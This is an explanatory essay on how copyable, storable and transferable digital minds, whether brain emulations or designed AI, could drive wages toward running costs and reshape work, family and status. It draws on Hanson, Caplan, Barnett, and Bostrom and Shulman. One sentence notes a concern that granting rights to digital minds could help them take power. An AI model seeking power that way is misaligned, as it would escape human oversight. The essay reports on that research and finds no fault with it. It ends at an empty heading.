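# How copyable, storable and transferable minds could change society and the economy

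## What it means to copy, store and send a mind

A digital mind is any mind that runs as software on a computer. It might be a model of one person's brain, or a system that engineers built without copying anyone. People routinely copy software, store it and send it over networks, and they could do the same with a digital mind. A law firm could train one lawyer and run a thousand copies of her. A worker whose machine burned down could restart from a copy saved the night before, and a mind could travel to another continent in the time it takes to transfer a file. Economists and philosophers have asked since the 1990s how this would affect wages, families, cities and governments, and whether the change would be as large as the moves from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

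Writers differ on how much the word "mind" implies. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reserves "digital mind" for computer systems capable of subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) leaves open whether such systems have thoughts or experiences at all. The looser usage is enough for most economic questions, because an employer cares whether the work gets done. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog Cold Takes that unconscious duplicates of people could still be enormously productive. Consciousness matters a great deal, however, to the question of what anyone would owe such a mind.

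### Why software can do what a brain cannot

In a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton contrasted digital computers with a low-power analog machine that learns by exploiting the quirks of its own parts. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published his summary as *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture, but physically different ones can carry out exactly the same computation. What the analog machine learns works only on its own hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. A newer machine can acquire the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, which is slow.

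Human workers have the same limits as the analog machine. A lawyer's knowledge depends on the connections among her own brain cells, and nobody can read those connections out or write them into another brain. Her firm cannot save a copy of her mind to restore after an illness, and she has to travel in person to work elsewhere. If the firm wants a second lawyer like her, it has to find another person and wait for that person to be educated. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a fresh copy of a complete, up-to-date digital mind can immediately replace a deleted one, while human reproduction takes nine months to produce a baby.

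Speed also differs, because biology sets the pace of brain cells, while a program runs faster on faster hardware. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and they think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. The clock comparison is only suggestive, because simulating a brain for the time one neuron takes to fire would need a vast number of clock ticks. The real speed would depend on how well engineers could spread the work over many processors at once.

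### Two routes to a digital mind

One route copies a brain. An emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Older writing calls it an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who has written more than anyone on its social effects, shortens it to "em". Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a conference talk, named three things that an emulation needs:

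- computers, in quantity, that are fast and work in parallel (and cheap enough to be worth using);
- scans of a brain at fine spatial and chemical resolution;
- a model of each type of brain cell, which gives the signals the cell sends out, and the changes inside it, for any signals that come in.

The builders would then go through the scan cell by cell, assign each cell the model for its type, and connect the models as the original cells were connected. If the cell models are good enough, the resulting emulation should respond to a question or a job offer much as the original person would. Nobody would have to understand how a brain produces legal reasoning. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared the process to porting, in which programmers move software to a new type of machine without rewriting it. They need to understand the program's language but not its design. He argued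 that good enough cell models ought to exist, because physics and biochemistry act locally and brains keep working despite small disturbances, though he granted that the models might be hard to find. The emulation would also need robotic or virtual eyes, ears and hands, without which he thought it would probably go mad.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the work a little differently, into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and "emulation and embodiment", meaning the running model and the body it controls. Recording is included because a map of the wiring leaves out much of how the cells behave. The report finds that no method yet captures the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species, so a human emulation remains a long way off.

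The other route is designed AI, which developers build by training or programming, and which includes today's language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a model as layers of simple connected units, where the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training runs the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The developer can then store the finished weights in a set of computer files. Any machine with enough memory can load the files and run the model, which engineers call inference, and thousands of machines can do this at once for different customers. The developer of an "open-weight" model lets anyone download the files.

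Copying designed AI is already routine, but it differs from copying a person. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and what it picks up during a task is stored in the text it has read and written so far. Someone duplicating an AI agent halfway through a job would need that text as well as the weights. An emulation's state, by contrast, would hold its skills and memories together, as a brain does.

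The two routes also support different conclusions. In his 2012 talk, Hanson first considered any machine that can replace people at work and whose contents can move from one unit to another. Such a machine can last as long as someone maintains it, travel by communication line, and multiply as fast as factories turn out hardware. He then turned to emulations, which remember being human and would still fall in love, argue and gossip. Claims about family life among copies depend on these human origins, but claims about the supply of labor mostly don't.

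### One lawyer, copied, saved and sent

In an example from Hanson's 1994 article, an emulated woman works as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay to have her copied. A copy is a second running instance that starts with the same memories and skills as the first and then has its own experiences. To make one, technicians read out the state of her emulated brain and write it into a second, blank one, while the first carries on undisturbed. The two lawyers are identical at first, but by the end of the week they have met different clients and remember different things.

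The original and the copy also own different things. Hanson supposes that the original lawyer keeps her painting, her spouse and her job, while the copy starts from scratch, with full legal training but no job. He thinks the lawyer would plausibly agree to this if she believed the copy would find life worth living on what it could earn. The copy might even begin in debt, having borrowed the price of its own hardware, and still be glad to exist. Hanson argues that if everyone willing to make such copies did so, wages would fall toward the cost of running a mind.

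A backup is a stored state from which a mind can restart if the running instance is lost. It does no work and has no experiences while in storage. If the lawyer saves her state on Wednesday night and a fire destroys her hardware on Thursday evening, her firm can load Wednesday's state into a new machine, and she resumes with no memory of Thursday. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that emulations could afford to save themselves at least once every five minutes of their own experience, which would limit the loss to those few minutes. Philosophers disagree about whether the restarted lawyer is the same person.

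Something close to mind storage already exists for designed AI. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could run them again. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first of its models to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Stored weights preserve the trained model but do not by themselves preserve its conversations with users.

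A transfer sends a mind's state over a network, to run on other hardware or to control another body. Hanson wrote in 1994 that ordinary communication lines could carry uploads long distances, provided that their brains had the extra wiring to read a state out and write it in. If the lawyer has a client in another city, she could be transferred there as long as suitable hardware is waiting. She has traveled if the sending machine erases its copy of her state, but if that machine keeps running her, there are now two of her.

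She could instead leave her brain where it is and remotely control a body in the other city, or meet the client in virtual reality. Signal delay then limits how far apart they can be. By Hanson's 2012 figures, a mind at human speed could hold a virtual meeting with someone on the far side of the Earth without noticing the delay. At 16 times human speed, the other person would have to be within about 1,000 kilometers, and at 256 times, within about 60.

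A thief who intercepts a mind sent as data gets a copy that can be put to work, for example as a lawyer. Hanson expected emulations without strong cryptography to be wary of traveling this way. He warned that thieves could turn one stolen copy into millions and torture them into working as slaves on hidden machines.

Most of the cost of a digital mind comes from running it, and little comes from copying its data. The running cost covers the hardware, energy, cooling and upkeep needed to run the mind for a given time. Two digital lawyers therefore cost about twice as much to run as one, however quickly the second was copied from the first. Similarly, Anthropic calls preserving its models' weights a small and low-cost step, but says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models.

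Nobody has built an emulation, but Hanson estimates that the cost of running one would be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times it. At a thousand times human speed, the lawyer would live through a working year in under nine hours. Her hourly cost would be about a thousand times higher, but the cost of each contract she drafted would hardly change. At a thousandth of human speed, she would cost very little to run, and one day of her life would take almost three calendar years. Hanson imagines this as a cheap form of retirement. Shulman and Bostrom agree that cost and speed would rise nearly together at first, but add that cost would rise faster than speed as hardware approached its technical limits.

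### Where the question came from

Science fiction had used emulated minds for years before economists took an interest. In his 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson mostly set aside puzzles about consciousness and identity and asked what ordinary economics implies if people can copy workers. He started by assuming that designing an intelligence from scratch might be harder than copying one, although he acknowledged in a footnote that the computers of the day might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if anyone had known how to program it.

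The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explored the risk that unchecked evolution might keep producing complex, intelligent organization while gradually eliminating the forms of life that people value. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop, was the first detailed roadmap for the technology. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favor groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. He made a similar argument about intelligent software in general in a seminar that year. Hanson's 2016 book inspired much of Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), though Karnofsky found the book overly specific in many places and did not expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much.

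Hanson argues that copying would drive wages down to the cost of running a copy, while total wealth would grow very fast. A more hopeful view is that ordinary people would keep their wages or live well on what they own. Hanson shares the second hope, having argued in 1994 that people who never uploaded could stop working and still grow richer if they held shares, land and loans to uploads. Bostrom, Shulman and Karnofsky put more weight on government, because the result may depend on who is allowed to make copies, what rights the copies have, and whether an early ruler can make a regime permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) continues this line of work, giving reasons for letting digital people own property and make contracts but cautioning that some rights could make it easier for them to take power.

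*The Age of Em* describes the future Hanson expects under stated assumptions, without recommending it. "I'm not advocating for this world," he said in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. In a June 2016 notice for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the book's stated method of focusing first on expectations "rather than on hopes or fears". Caplan still suspected some salesmanship, since Hanson also tries to persuade readers that they would like this future once they had it. The book does contain advice, including a call to speed up research on cell models.

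It assumes that emulation works and becomes cheap, and that engineers can copy an emulated brain and change its speed but, beyond a few adjustments, cannot usefully rearrange it. It also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that designed AI is less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. The last assumption has held up least well. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading AI systems match or outperform experts on standardized tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, though they still fail at some basic tasks.

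## The view that copying pushes wages down to the cost of running a mind

Hanson argues that if a trained copy earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another. Each new copy adds to the supply of labor in its trade and lowers pay there, so copying continues until the next copy would just cover its costs. Workers then earn a subsistence wage, which just covers their cost of existing. For a digital mind that is its running cost, which might be far below what a human needs for food and rent.

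### How the wage falls

Hanson set out the steps in 1994 using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. To illustrate them with invented figures, suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and an emulated one costs $5,000 a year to run, including repayments on its hardware. A lender buys the hardware for a copy and takes the repayments out of its pay. The copy has $95,000 a year left after its running cost, so the lender takes little risk and looks for another copy to finance.

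Suppose the lawyer will agree to a new copy as long as it can earn more than $6,000 a year. As the copies compete for clients, pay drops to $50,000 and then to $20,000, but she keeps agreeing until it reaches $6,000. Clients buy much more legal work at that price, so there are more contract lawyers than before. But many of the earlier ones no longer work in the field, and a large share of those who do are copies of her.

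io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview with Hanson, gives a more exact account of where the wage settles. It has to cover the hardware and its operation, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. The training share is small because all the trained copies split it. If a firm spends $500,000 to train a tax specialist and then makes 10,000 copies of her, each copy has to earn back only $50.

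Talent would also add little to pay. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson reasons that the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others, so wages would differ mainly by the cost of training. Employers now hire few lawyers and many janitors because lawyers cost more, but they would then hire more lawyers.

Even if nobody in a trade had become an emulation, the trade would be safe from copies only for a while. If it paid enough to cover the cost of learning it, a copy could borrow money, learn the trade and multiply. Hanson expected delays, because people learn most of a job by working beside others and early emulations would lack good bodies. He therefore thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. A thousand copies of one person might do badly at creative work, where employers want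 different ways of thinking. But he thought a large number of standardized workers might find it easier to build a reputation in contract law.

### Why a few willing minds are enough

Hanson accepted in 1994 that most people would refuse to be copied if their copies had to work hard for bare upkeep. In a human labor market, their refusal would hold wages up, because employers would run out of people willing to accept less. Copying removes that shortage. If 999 lawyers out of 1,000 hold out for $50,000 and one accepts $6,000, her copies can fill every opening.

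In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs as emulations and engineers have 1,000 useful adjustments to an emulated mind. For the lawyer, that means no more than about $20,000. These numbers are educated guesses, since there is no labor market of emulations to check them against. The book's *Introduction* adds that most emulations would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, who would be capable, focused workaholics on the level of Olympic medalists or heads of state.

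Lenders would narrow the choice further because they want their loans repaid. In 1994 Hanson expected them to look for the few capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", meaning people who would work well for very little and still be glad to exist. As wages fell, no one would make more copies of anyone more demanding, and the workforce would come to share the values of those who remained.

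Natural selection can in principle do the same to humans. A wish for large families spreads if parents pass it on to their children. Hanson's example was the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that had averaged nine children per family for a century. But human generations are long, and the world now changes before such selection gets far. Among emulations, a new generation could arrive as fast as factories built hardware, and a copy would begin with all of its original's values, whereas a child may reject its parents' values. Hanson therefore thought Darwinian evolution of values would "once again become a powerful force in human history".

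He expected long-run selection to favor minds that put their money wherever it brought the highest return, whether in new copies, new skills or enough leisure to keep working well. They would give up luxuries that did nothing for their output and take gambles that most people would refuse, such as making a copy that will probably fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. He did not expect the winners to be the poorest minds or those keenest on copying. Minds that dislike making copies would hold a shrinking share of wealth, while those that copy themselves for company would multiply for a time and then fall behind, because the copies would not earn back the money spent on them.

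Writers disagree about how much of a human personality would survive this. In a critique for Econlib (2016), Caplan asked why employers would not just copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander went further in a review, expecting employers to remove sexual desire and add stimulants until workers thought only about the task at hand. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that such workers would be worse at their jobs. He argued that breaks make people more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships.

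In another reply, *Caplan on Age of Em* on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognizably human. These arguments are good if engineers can only copy minds and slightly adjust them, as his book assumes. They are weaker if engineers learn to redesign minds, because a redesigned worker might notice problems without needing a social life. For designed AI, the question is open from the start because its developers never had a human personality to preserve.

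### Machines that raise wages before they lower them

For about two centuries, machines have mostly raised the pay of the people who work with them. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tried to explain how wages could still collapse later. Horses went through both stages, as carriages made them more useful and cars later replaced them. The paper's argument applies to both emulations and designed AI because it depends only on what a machine costs and which jobs it can do.

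The simplest version is a standard growth model with one change. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. The change is that labor has two parts, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them.

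At first such machines cost too much, so nobody builds them and U is zero. As ordinary computers get cheaper, businesses buy more of them, output per person rises, and wages rise in proportion. When computers become cheap enough, investors start to build machine workers too, and then put computers to whichever of the two uses is more profitable. A machine worker's yearly wage must therefore match the cost of owning the machine for a year, which is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which its price is falling. If interest is 5 percent and computer prices halve every two years, a $10,000 machine has to earn about $4,000 in its first year (the model leaves out wear). Two years later an equally good machine costs $5,000, and the wage has halved. Humans who do the same work earn the same wage, even if it is less than they need to live.

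In this model, other capital grows at the same pace as output. With Hanson's sample numbers, both grow 45 percent a year, but the supply of machine workers grows about 80 percent a year because each one keeps getting cheaper. Every worker therefore has less and less capital to work with.

A more realistic version ranks all jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and they take over more jobs as they get cheaper. A computer replaces the person whose job it takes, but it makes everyone else's work more valuable, because each job is worth more when the others are done well. Human wages can therefore rise for a long time before they fall. Computers could still take over most jobs quickly. Suppose the human advantage in a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking is three times that in a job a quarter of the way up. If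 computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 percent a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years.

Hanson also found conditions under which wages would never fall. If customers keep spending a constant share of their income on services that only a human can provide, perhaps for the status of having a human waiter, human wages keep rising with output. They could also keep rising if the human advantage grew without limit as jobs got harder.

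The forecast is hard to test early because Hanson's theory and the theory that machines will always help workers both predict rising wages in the years before machines can do most jobs. Their predictions differ only when few jobs are left in which people have an advantage.

### A worked example

Whether wages fall also depends on how fast the other inputs to production can grow. Consider a simpler economy in which output is K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. If markets are competitive, workers receive 60 percent of income and the owners of capital receive 40 percent. The wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is 0.6 × (K/L)^0.4. It therefore depends only on capital per worker, and halving capital per worker cuts the wage by about a quarter.

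Suppose copying multiplies the number of workers while the stock of capital stays fixed. For the wage to fall twentyfold, from $100,000 to $5,000, capital per worker has to shrink by a factor of 20^2.5, or about 1,789, which requires about 1,789 times as many workers. Output and the return on each unit of capital both rise about 89-fold. Workers as a group still receive 60 percent of income, so their total pay also rises about 89-fold, but they divide it among about 1,789 times as many people.

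The result changes if builders can add capital as well. The table shows three cases, all with 1,789 times as many workers.

| Growth in capital | Wage | Output | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls 20-fold | Rises 89-fold | Rises 89-fold |
| 10-fold | Falls 8-fold | Rises 225-fold | Rises 22-fold |
| 1,789-fold | Unchanged | Rises 1,789-fold | Unchanged |

Copying minds lowers wages only if something workers need, such as factories, grows more slowly than the number of workers. That slower growth might not last. If each factory earns 89 times what it used to, as in the top row, investors will want to build factories instead of more copies. The forecast therefore depends on whether investors can build factories as fast as they can add minds.

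In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI considers designed AI that can replace people in every task, including physical ones. He notes that the world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job, slowed by planning and permits. AI workers could then crowd the existing factories and roads, and wages would crash. But he adds that the same AI could speed up construction and research, and he thinks it plausible that faster innovation would keep human wages stable or rising for many years.

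Over a longer period, Barnett expects wages to fall because production needs a fixed factor, an input such as land that cannot be multiplied at will. Technology can offset this scarcity only while it keeps improving, and he argues that improvement must eventually slow, since even 1 percent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years.

As the workforce grows, a fixed factor such as land may have only a weak effect on wages at first. If land receives a tenth of all income, technology and the amount of land stay fixed, and capital grows in proportion to the number of workers, it takes about ten trillion times as many workers to cut wages to a twentieth of their starting level. That is roughly 43 doublings, which would take centuries at familiar growth rates but less than four years if the workforce doubled every month, close to the pace Hanson expects of an emulation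 economy.

If capital does keep up, the lawyer still earns $100,000 while a copy costs $5,000 to run, so everyone wants hardware to run more copies. Unless factories can meet that demand, the price of hardware rises until a copy costs nearly as much as it earns. The wage would then fall in line with the running cost, as Hanson says, but both would be high. Similarly, in the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), human wages settle at the value of the computing power that would be needed to do the same work.

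### The comparison with Malthus

Hanson calls the low wages he describes "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall to near subsistence. In a farming society, a good harvest or a better plow lets more children survive. When they grow up, they share the same land, so each produces less, and income drops until the population stops growing. According to Barnett, technology improved too slowly before the Industrial Revolution to prevent this. Innovation then began to outpace population growth, and wages rose.

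In 1994 Hanson argued that such an escape is secure only while an economy can grow faster than people can have babies. Copying would remove the limit that births place on population growth, because the number of minds could grow as fast as factories could make hardware. Even Caplan, who considers the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the last few centuries, writes in the Bet On It post that it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

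*The Age of Em* describes near-subsistence wages as the usual condition of almost all animals, of almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and of a billion people when Hanson wrote it. Caplan answered that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about their child's future. Hanson replied that he was giving context, not trying to reassure anyone.

Hanson also claims, more surprisingly, that a poor emulation need not suffer much. A poor farmer goes hungry because food is expensive relative to wages. An emulation has to cover its running cost, but a comfortable virtual house adds little to that. It has no body to fall ill, and it does not have to feel pain or hunger. It would still work long hours, perhaps 12 a day by its own clock, and have almost nothing left after paying its running cost. Hanson argues that low status hurts less where nearly everyone is poor. Unlike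 a starving farmer, an emulation whose income drops can also reduce its living costs by running more slowly.

Caplan's strongest objection is that employers might inflict pain on purpose. He notes that free workers quit if an employer hurts them, but that Stalin's and Hitler's labor camps used pain freely because prisoners could not leave. He returned to the subject for Econlib in July 2016, arguing that, morality and law aside, masters' only selfish reason to treat workers well is that they do not know how much each worker can do. Copying would remove that reason, because an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to see what they can achieve, and then punish every later copy that falls short.

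Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labor, and that employers who want careful or creative work mostly motivate people in other ways. He reviewed research on slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, and found that slaves were usually a minority of the population even where slavery was common. Masters often gave slaves in complex jobs some freedom and let them keep part of what they earned. He also argued that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence, because a master gains only the difference between the wage and the slave's upkeep.

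That last argument fails if fear makes a worker produce more, since the master would keep the extra output too. The historical evidence is stronger, but it comes from masters who could not test a punishment on one copy and then start again from an unharmed backup. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that someone would probably use torture to reshape emulations' values if it worked, though he suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. He is probably right that fear is a poor way to get good legal work out of a person, but a cruel owner who could easily experiment on copies would have many more chances to find exceptions.

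### Testing the premises

The argument depends on free entry, meaning that new competitors can always undercut anyone who charges too much. In a footnote to his 1994 article, Hanson specified that there must be enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high. He also expected some copy families (all the copies descended from one original mind) to decide centrally how many copies to make. Such a family could charge more than the cost of running a copy, much as a software company charges more than the cost of one extra download to recover its development costs. A family twice as productive as its nearest rival could charge almost twice as much for an hour's work before clients switched.

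In the same article he described how entry could fail. If scanning a brain costs far more than copying an emulation, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Those few dozen families of copies could agree on pay more easily than a thousand could. Similarly, the price of designed AI would fall to its running cost only if several developers offered systems of similar ability. A developer with no serious rival could drive human wages down and still charge customers well above what its system costs to run.

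Hardware also has to be cheap compared with human wages. If an emulation cost $1 million a year to run, it could compete only for the best-paid jobs, and most people's pay might rise because emulations made their work more valuable. Once hardware is cheap enough, how far wages could fall depends on energy as well as chips. Barnett expects designed AI eventually to need no more energy than a human for the same work, because even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, it would not get tired or lose concentration. He puts the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are personal guesses about wages alone, and people might also live on dividends or government support.

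A copy that owns nothing might refuse to repay a loan. Hanson's 1994 solution was to hold its relatives responsible. Lenders could refuse credit to any family with a member who had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the family as a whole, if the law allowed it. The fall in wages does not depend on this working. In his growth model, an investor can recover the cost of a machine worker either through a debt that the worker repays or by owning it outright, and the wage is the same either way, though the copy's freedom differs. Hanson expects debt to be "good enough" for most jobs, because slavery damages motivation, but he concedes that full control would probably be more efficient for some. Designed AI belongs to its developer or user today, so it needs no loan.

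Finally, the view requires that nothing effectively limits copying. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an email exchange from the previous year, the bioethicist James Hughes objected that laws on wages, hours and collective bargaining have always shaped what workers earn, and that a society could also restrict copying. Hanson agreed that laws could raise pay, but said that keeping wages far above the cost of making a copy would require preventing the vast majority of possible copies from existing. The further wages rose above that cost, the more an employer would gain by running hidden copies, and the harsher enforcement would have to be. He found it hard to imagine regulation raising emulations' wages more than tenfold, perhaps from $1 a year to $10.

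## Work, family and rank in a society of copies

Cheap copying would change how people work and live as well as what they earn. An employer who can copy a worker at any moment has to decide whom to train, how long each copy should run, and which colleagues to copy with her. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson derives much of the emulations' social life from these decisions. He derives the rest from the assumption that emulations stay human enough to want friends, spouses and status.

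### A few people in most of the jobs

A firm that hires human engineers has to train each one, and it settles for mediocre ones because good ones are scarce. If it could copy engineers, it could train a hundred candidates in different ways, pick the best and fill every opening with copies of her. Hanson therefore expects employers to want wide variety among trainees but very little among workers. Firms could experiment with unusual educations because a failure would waste only one trainee, while a success would benefit every later copy. Emulated children would be rare, and a promising child might be as well known as a celebrity because so many later copies would know the details of her life.

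An engineer almost as good as the best would find little work, because the best engineer could be copied to meet demand. Hanson therefore expects copies of only about a thousand people to fill most jobs, though he put the figure at a few hundred in an interview with MIT IDE. If copies of 1,000 people shared a trillion jobs equally, there would be a billion copies of each person. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Hanson said that a few suppliers already dominate most industries and that copying would concentrate labor in the same way.

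Each family of copies might go by a single name, such as John. Everyone would have worked with other Johns and would know what to expect of a new one, which would put members of rare families at a disadvantage. Hanson expects the first families to come from people at the height of their careers in fields with many potential customers, such as law and software. Demand would soon move to younger people, who adapt more easily. Since early scans would probably destroy the brain, he foresees companies asking parents to let them scan gifted young children.

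### One engineer's working day

Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, often in tasks that take about an hour as the copy experiences it. He estimates that they would cost a half to a third as much as workers who continue from day to day. Because human minds get tired, a continuing worker needs hardware while she sleeps, relaxes and eventually retires, but a short-lived copy starts rested, works and stops.

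In this example, with invented figures, an engineer's hardware costs $1 for each hour she experiences. She wakes up rested, and her firm has 100 jobs that will each take eight hours. The firm makes 99 copies of her, so 100 of her start work at 8:00. Ninety check the strength calculations for 90 existing bridges. Nine try out different designs for a new footbridge. The hundredth, who will keep running afterward, meets a client who wants to build with a new kind of steel.

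At 4:00 the 99 short-lived copies file their reports and end, or retire to a very slow speed. Hanson thinks most would see this as forgetting a day rather than dying. The hundredth reads the reports, spends the evening with friends and goes to sleep, and the firm copies her again in the morning. Each short-lived copy costs $8, while the continuing engineer costs $24 because she needs hardware for 24 hours to do the same eight hours of work. The day's work costs $816, compared with $2,400 if all 100 carried on. If they worked 12 hours a day, as Hanson expects, the firm would save about half. At a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, the eight-hour shift would last about 29 seconds.

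Most of what the 99 copies learned is lost, because only their reports remain. In a talk about the book, Hanson treated emulations as black boxes, which means that nobody can merge the copies' memories. A continuing engineer costs three times as much per day, so she is worth keeping only if her experience lets her do three times as much as a fresh copy. For that to be true, the fresh copy would have to spend more than five hours and 20 minutes of its eight-hour day catching up on what yesterday's copy knew. A routine bridge check needs far less catching up than that, but a long negotiation might need that much. When a reader of Econlib asked why anyone would keep an emulation running after its task, Hanson answered that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers.

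A lesson is worth far more if the engineer who learns it is the one the firm will copy. Suppose the client meeting teaches her a shortcut that saves 1 percent of the time on every job. A lone worker would save about five minutes a day, but 100 copies would save eight hours a day between them. The firm should therefore give the most instructive job to the engineer it plans to keep and copy. It could also wait until evening and keep whichever copy learned the most useful lessons that day.

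The copy of a worker that carries on might remember an easy life. Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. Each day, 1,000 copies of him each did a two-hour job and only one carried on, so about 99 percent of their combined hours went to work. Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), on Slate Star Codex, goes further and suggests that an employer could give a worker one vacation and then start every later shift from her state at the end of it. She would always arrive refreshed, but she would never learn anything new.

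Copies can also work together in ways that separate people cannot. Hanson imagines a designer who conceives a large system and then splits into copies who work out its parts. Because the copies all remember the original idea, the system could be larger and more coherent than any that one person now designs and others carry out.

Short-lived copies can keep secrets. Suppose a steelmaker will not reveal its recipe to an engineer. She and the steelmaker's chemist could each send a copy into a sealed virtual room, where the chemist's copy explains the recipe. The engineer's copy sends out only a yes or no to her question, and then both copies end. She can trust the answer because it comes from a copy made of her own mind an hour earlier.

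Ninety checks by copies of one engineer are not independent, which is a weakness the cost figures don't account for. If the engineer misjudges a certain kind of weld, all her copies will misjudge it too.

### Teams, couples and copy families

If a colleague confides in one of the 99 copies at lunch, the engineer will remember nothing about it the next day. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, who start work together and end or retire together. Where employers need many identical teams, he expects members to almost always stay together and to find most of their friends inside the team. They would be similar in age but differ in how they think and where they get their information. In specialized jobs with few openings, colleagues would come and go more independently.

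Emulations would not need sex to reproduce, but Hanson expects most to still want love and lasting partners. A couple could look up how earlier couples copied from the same two people had fared. Fitch pointed out that one divorce might then make all the other copies of that couple nervous. If employers wanted more copies of one partner than of the other, some copies would be left without a spouse. Hanson suggests that partners could offset some of this imbalance by running at different speeds.

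He also expects the typical emulation to be married, religious and conscientious, because those traits are correlated with productivity today. This is one of his weaker inferences, because a trait that is somewhat more common among productive people may still be uncommon among the thousand most productive, and marriage may result from success rather than cause it.

Outside her team, the engineer would have millions of relatives with her character and her early memories. Hanson thinks copies would trust their families more than people now trust siblings or identical twins. A family could therefore finance its members, accept liability for them, bargain with employers and buy goods on their behalf. It could also advise the engineer through a voice in her ear, using records of what happened to similar copies who faced the same choice. The family would have a reason to police its members, because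 a client cheated by one copy would hesitate to hire another.

Strong loyalty within families would cause problems for everyone else. An engineer who inspects a bridge that her own copy designed may be tempted to overlook a fault. Hanson expects nepotism to be a bigger problem among emulations than among humans, so he thinks emulations would need strong rules against it and would rely less on expert judgment.

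Copies might also become rivals for the same job. Hanson told Fitch he had "really struggled with" how emulations would feel about their copies, because no existing relationship is much like it. He suggested that families might keep members from seeing one another and pass on advice indirectly. But a family that has to keep its members apart to prevent rivalry sounds less united than his comparison with twins implies.

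### Why speed would become rank

In Hanson's forecast, pay varies little from one emulation to another, but speed varies enormously. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast because speed is more valuable in their jobs. For example, a manager who runs eight times as fast as her staff has eight minutes to think for every minute they experience, so she can supervise more people.

In The Age of Em, Robin Hanson expects copied minds to cluster by running speed, because minds that talk to each other all day need to run at similar speeds. Each cluster would be about eight times faster than the next one down, and the clusters would become social classes. Faster minds would cost more to run, hold more of the senior jobs and react sooner to news. Since any mind with money could rent extra speed for an hour, minds would show off with clever talk more than with fast talk.

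The classes would develop different cultures. A slow emulation could speed up for a while, visit a faster group and hear a new kind of music. By the time its slow friends had tried the music, the fast group would have moved on to something else. Slow-running retirees would rank lowest. Hanson compares them to ghosts, who are all around but live in the past and influence almost nothing. He thinks emulations would resent having to slow down and would see it as failure.

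### Would employers copy only the docile?

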